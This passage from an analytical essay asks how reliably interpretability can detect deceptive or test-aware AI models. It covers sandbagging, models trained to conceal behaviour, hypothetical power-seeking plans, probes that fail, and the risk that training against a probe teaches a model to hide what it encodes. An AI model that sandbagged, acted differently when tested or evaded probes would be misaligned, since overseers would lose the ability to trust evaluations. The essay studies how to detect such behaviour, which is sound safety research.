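The rate may well be lower on natural cases than on planted ones. The sandbagging direction that Konrad and colleagues trained into one model was much stronger than the model's original distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones. Natural conditions may also depend on many weak signs. But some planted cases are unusually hard because researchers trained the models to conceal the behaviour, as in the auditing game and AuditBench. The rate on planted cases could therefore be too high or too low for natural ones, though it is riskier to assume that natural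 cases are easier.

Small samples add further uncertainty. If a search finds 8 of 10 planted circuits, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 44% to 97%. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that a circuit exists after a search finds none would range from about 0.3% to 6.4%. This range doesn't account for any difference between planted and natural cases.

A better benchmark could use conditionals that arose in training without being planted and that researchers have since traced. One candidate is the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names. Auditors who had never heard of it could try to find it. This benchmark would still favour the kinds of circuit that current methods can trace, but it would remove the bias that comes from using planted circuits.

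Some deceptive models may have no deceptive plan to find at the time of an audit. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about its deception, just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still seize it if given the chance. Searching its activations on ordinary prompts would find no such plan, however good the tools were. The weights would still determine what the model did when the opportunity came, but an analyst would have to work that out without seeing it happen.

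Repeating the search helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. If two searches have the same error rates and their errors are independent, finding nothing twice lowers the probability that a circuit exists from 10% to about 0.5%. If the second search always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 2.4%, where the first search left it. Two sparse autoencoders that both miss rare features would be closer to the second case. A probe combined with retraining would probably be closer to the first, because the methods fail for different reasons.

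### Interpretability as a dependable check

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects searches to become much more reliable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, meaning a scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. A developer could scan a model, retrain it, and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. He also wrote that Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

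He argues that the alternative, testing a model for deceit by talking to it, is like trying to identify a terrorist by asking people whether they are one. The answers can be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He also points to recent progress. Researchers could now identify millions of concepts in a model and trace the steps between them, which they could not do a year earlier. Several teams, some using interpretability tools, had also found a problem that colleagues had deliberately introduced into a model.

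In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei gives what may be the best argument for looking inside a model. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers can set up, but testers who understood the model's mechanism could, in principle, deduce what it would do in other situations. Similarly, someone who opens a watch that keeps perfect time may see a worn part that will soon fail.

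But weak behavioural tests do not make interpretability strong. Amodei himself reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3%. The watch analogy also works only if someone knows which parts matter and what a worn one looks like, and we lack that knowledge for a network that recognises tests from many small signs.

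Amodei now describes interpretability as one of several independent ways to obtain safety; the 2026 essay lists it alongside better training, monitoring, public disclosure and legislation. His view of the pace of AI development has changed more. In 2025 he called the technology's progress inexorable and wrote of a race between interpretability and model intelligence, in which export controls might gain a year or two. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He still considers it important to look inside models, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it to see what it is actually doing".

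### One safeguard among several

Nanda once hoped researchers would fully reverse-engineer neural networks, but he no longer sees a realistic path to that. He summarises the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", but that nobody should expect any field of safety to provide certainty. He doubts that anyone can rigorously show that a deceptive circuit is absent. Wiblin noted that even if researchers understood 90% of what happens in a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

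Nanda therefore wants several imperfect safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 20% of cases and fail independently, only 0.8% of cases get past all three, but if they all miss the same cases, 20% still do. By his argument, interpretability is useful as long as its mistakes differ from those of the other safeguards, even if it isn't the best of them.

Nanda also prefers simple methods, and on the 80,000 Hours interview page he calls himself "a big convert to probes". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how his team stopped aiming for complete understanding and began choosing research tasks with measurable results on current models. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. For that purpose, a direction that changes the behaviour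 was useful without a full circuit.

One objection is that moderately reliable checks may not be enough for a model capable of evading them, and that simple methods give up the main advantage of understanding a mechanism. An analyst who understood how the model recognises tests might be able to predict its behaviour on a new kind of test, where a probe that works on known tests may fail. This is Amodei's argument about the watch, and it applies even to better probes. Nanda's position is still the more cautious guide to current decisions, because it doesn't depend on a level of understanding that nobody has reached.

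A developer could also try to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deceptive circuit. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, including any deceptive circuit in it. This would be a safeguard if the understood part worked well enough. So far it hasn't come close. GPT-4 became much less capable when it ran on activations rebuilt from a sparse autoencoder's features. A deceptive computation could also remain in the exact strengths of features that analysts believed they understood.

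### Systems too complex for small mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the goal makes sense. They argue that a neural network is a complex system, with a huge number of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributed. People often can't explain their own choices either. A driver may pick one parking space over the one next to it because of many small influences they can't name.

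Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a model could be compressed that much, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller one in the first place. Any short explanation will also leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks are often in those cases.

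If a model recognises tests by thousands of weak signs, it may have no small if-else circuit to find, even if it behaves very differently on tests. A short rule that fits most evaluations could then be wrong about the ones that matter. The decompilation results are consistent with this, since Huang and colleagues couldn't extract a program from any network that had failed to learn a general rule.

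An auditor who is asking about one conditional doesn't need to compress the whole model, because a complicated process can end in a simple variable. Deciding whether a request is harmful probably involves much of the network, yet Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off with a single direction in each of 13 models. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict errors they had not yet observed. They did this in a small model trained to be readable, so the result shows only that an explanation can sometimes reveal edge cases.

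Williams and colleagues argue that mechanistic research is not reductionist, because no level of description is more mechanistic than another. On this view, a claim that a direction controls a behaviour can be mechanistic even if nobody traces the individual neurons.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the essay's title suggests. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and changes behaviour by amplifying or suppressing them. This method could find a condition variable and show that it is causal. It would not locate the components that compute the variable, but they would say that an auditor doesn't need to find them. As with circuits that are not unique, that claim is more plausible if the auditor wants to suppress the variable during a test than if the auditor wants to predict which new inputs will activate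 it.

### What a developer or regulator could do with a find

A condition variable could help developers redesign evaluations. They could measure it on each prompt, remove details such as placeholder names or contrived emails, and see which changes lower it to its usual level in ordinary use. They would also have to check that the task still tests the same thing, since making blackmail less tempting could also make the scenario less recognisable as a test.

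Using the same measurement to train the model would be risky. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* repeats a warning that optimising against an interpreted thought also optimises against interpretability. If training penalised a high reading, the model might stop recognising tests, or might encode the same information in a form that the probe couldn't detect. Changing the evaluations avoids this problem because it leaves the weights alone, but a developer who keeps choosing prompts with low readings may select those where the model recognises the test and the probe misses it.

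Developers can also run evaluations with the variable for the condition suppressed, as Anthropic did with several Claude models. Suppression can remove useful caution along with test recognition, so the model may not behave as it would in ordinary use. Developers could check this by comparing how often the model misbehaves on normal tests, on tests with the variable suppressed, and in monitored real use on similar tasks. If the rate with suppression were closer to the real-use rate than the normal test rate was, that would support using suppression to study behaviour too rare or dangerous to observe in real use.

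A circuit would be most useful to a regulator if it led to a result that others could reproduce. An agency may be unable to judge a claim about directions in a residual stream, but it can compare the model's behaviour on two prompts that differ only in the detail the circuit responds to. Investigators would use the circuit to choose which detail to vary, and the difference in behaviour would be the evidence. Nanda emphasises that researchers also have to report when an alarming demonstration turns out to be harmless, as with the maths problems, so that decision-makers believe them when one isn't.

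A search that finds no circuit is much harder to use as evidence of safety, because a regulator would have to know how often the search misses real cases. In 2025, Amodei argued that it was too early to make companies scan their models, since it wasn't clear what a law should require. He proposed requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He later cited California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic supported, as examples of transparency legislation. If a company reports under such rules that it found no sign of a test-dependent circuit, the most useful details would be which conditions it searched for, how many known circuits the same search had found, and how often the search had reported a circuit in models that had none.
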